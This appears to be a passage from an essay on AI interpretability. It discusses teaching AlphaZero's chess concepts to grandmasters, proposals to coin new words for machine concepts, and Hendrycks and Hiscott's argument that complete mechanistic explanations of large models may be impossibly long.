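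The study gives stronger evidence that people can learn some machine concepts than that they can learn most of them. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another network could learn and taught them to some of the best chess players in the world. The failures are weak evidence that any concept is alien, because a concept that is hard to teach with only four examples may still be learnable. In one failure, AlphaZero valued space on the board above an extra pawn, and a grandmaster found the right move before the teaching but missed one afterwards. To show that a concept is alien, researchers would have to rule out every way of teaching it.

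### New words for machine concepts

The chess study used puzzles because people lacked words for AlphaZero's concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent the words. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activation matched the sentiment of a text reasonably well. Calling its concept "sentiment" suggests that it is the same as the human concept. A new word such as "sentiment-M" reminds people that the two may differ in ways nobody has yet worked out.

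Researchers can also add new words to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so Hewitt and colleagues added new lists and adjusted them using examples of better and worse responses, without changing the model's weights. One new word stood for a human concept of how long a response should be, and another for variety among responses. Users could put these words in ordinary prompts to control the model. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and the responses it produced gave clues to that concept.

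A word like this can be useful before anyone understands it. Doctors often name a syndrome long before they know its cause, and the name helps them collect and compare cases. But a user may control a model with a word indefinitely without learning what it means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They add that a new word succeeds only if the learner can grasp it, so their proposal does not help with alien concepts.

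Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will close the gap on their own. They expect it to widen as machines overtake people in more areas, since people do not yet know how to do what those machines can do. The Platonic hypothesis does not contradict this, because models could agree more and more with each other while moving away from people. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, and accept that specialised ones may rely on shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

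### Whether an explanation would be too long

Even if people can understand each concept in a network, there may be too many to hold in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If such compression were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

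Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with people is also reasonable. Drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next, because many small factors influenced the choice. A network's output may likewise have no short explanation. A summary could cover the typical cases, but much of a model's complexity handles unusual ones, and Hendrycks and Hiscott stress that the risks often lie in those.

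The objection is strong against the hope that one paragraph could explain a whole model, but Explanatory Optimism is a weaker claim, because it allows people time and external memory. Nobody can remember everything in a large library, but a page can explain how the catalogue works, and a reader can then look up any book. If a language model stores many facts in a similar way, a short account of how it retrieves them could be accurate even though a full list of the facts would be enormous. This also answers the argument that a short explanation would make the model unnecessary, because the account would not contain the facts themselves. Such an account helps less with the unusual cases, because researchers would have to know, before something went wrong, which part of the model to look up.

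Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla does one task, and the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. This drop in performance is evidence that the explanation was incomplete. The time required is a weaker objection now that AI agents can do much of the work, as they did in Tigges and colleagues' study of neurons.

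Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanistic explanation does not have to start from the smallest parts, and that a network may also have mechanisms made of large groups of units. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of air molecules. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether higher-level explanations are possible than about whether they should be mechanistic, meaning that they describe parts whose interactions produce the behaviour.

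Williams and colleagues accept many levels of mechanism because they reject the idea of one true way to divide a network, so a defender of the ontic view who adopts their whole position gives up the uniqueness claim. A realist could keep the levels and insist on one correct description at each, but would then need to show that the levels fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this may be difficult or even impossible, and compare it to deriving the laws of thermodynamics from those of particle physics.

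Higher-level explanations also leave things out. Hewitt and colleagues give the example "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage". Any chess player can understand this, and it fits the queen sacrifice. But it doesn't specify when AlphaZero will give up its queen. In the bishop puzzle, that choice depended on a single pawn.
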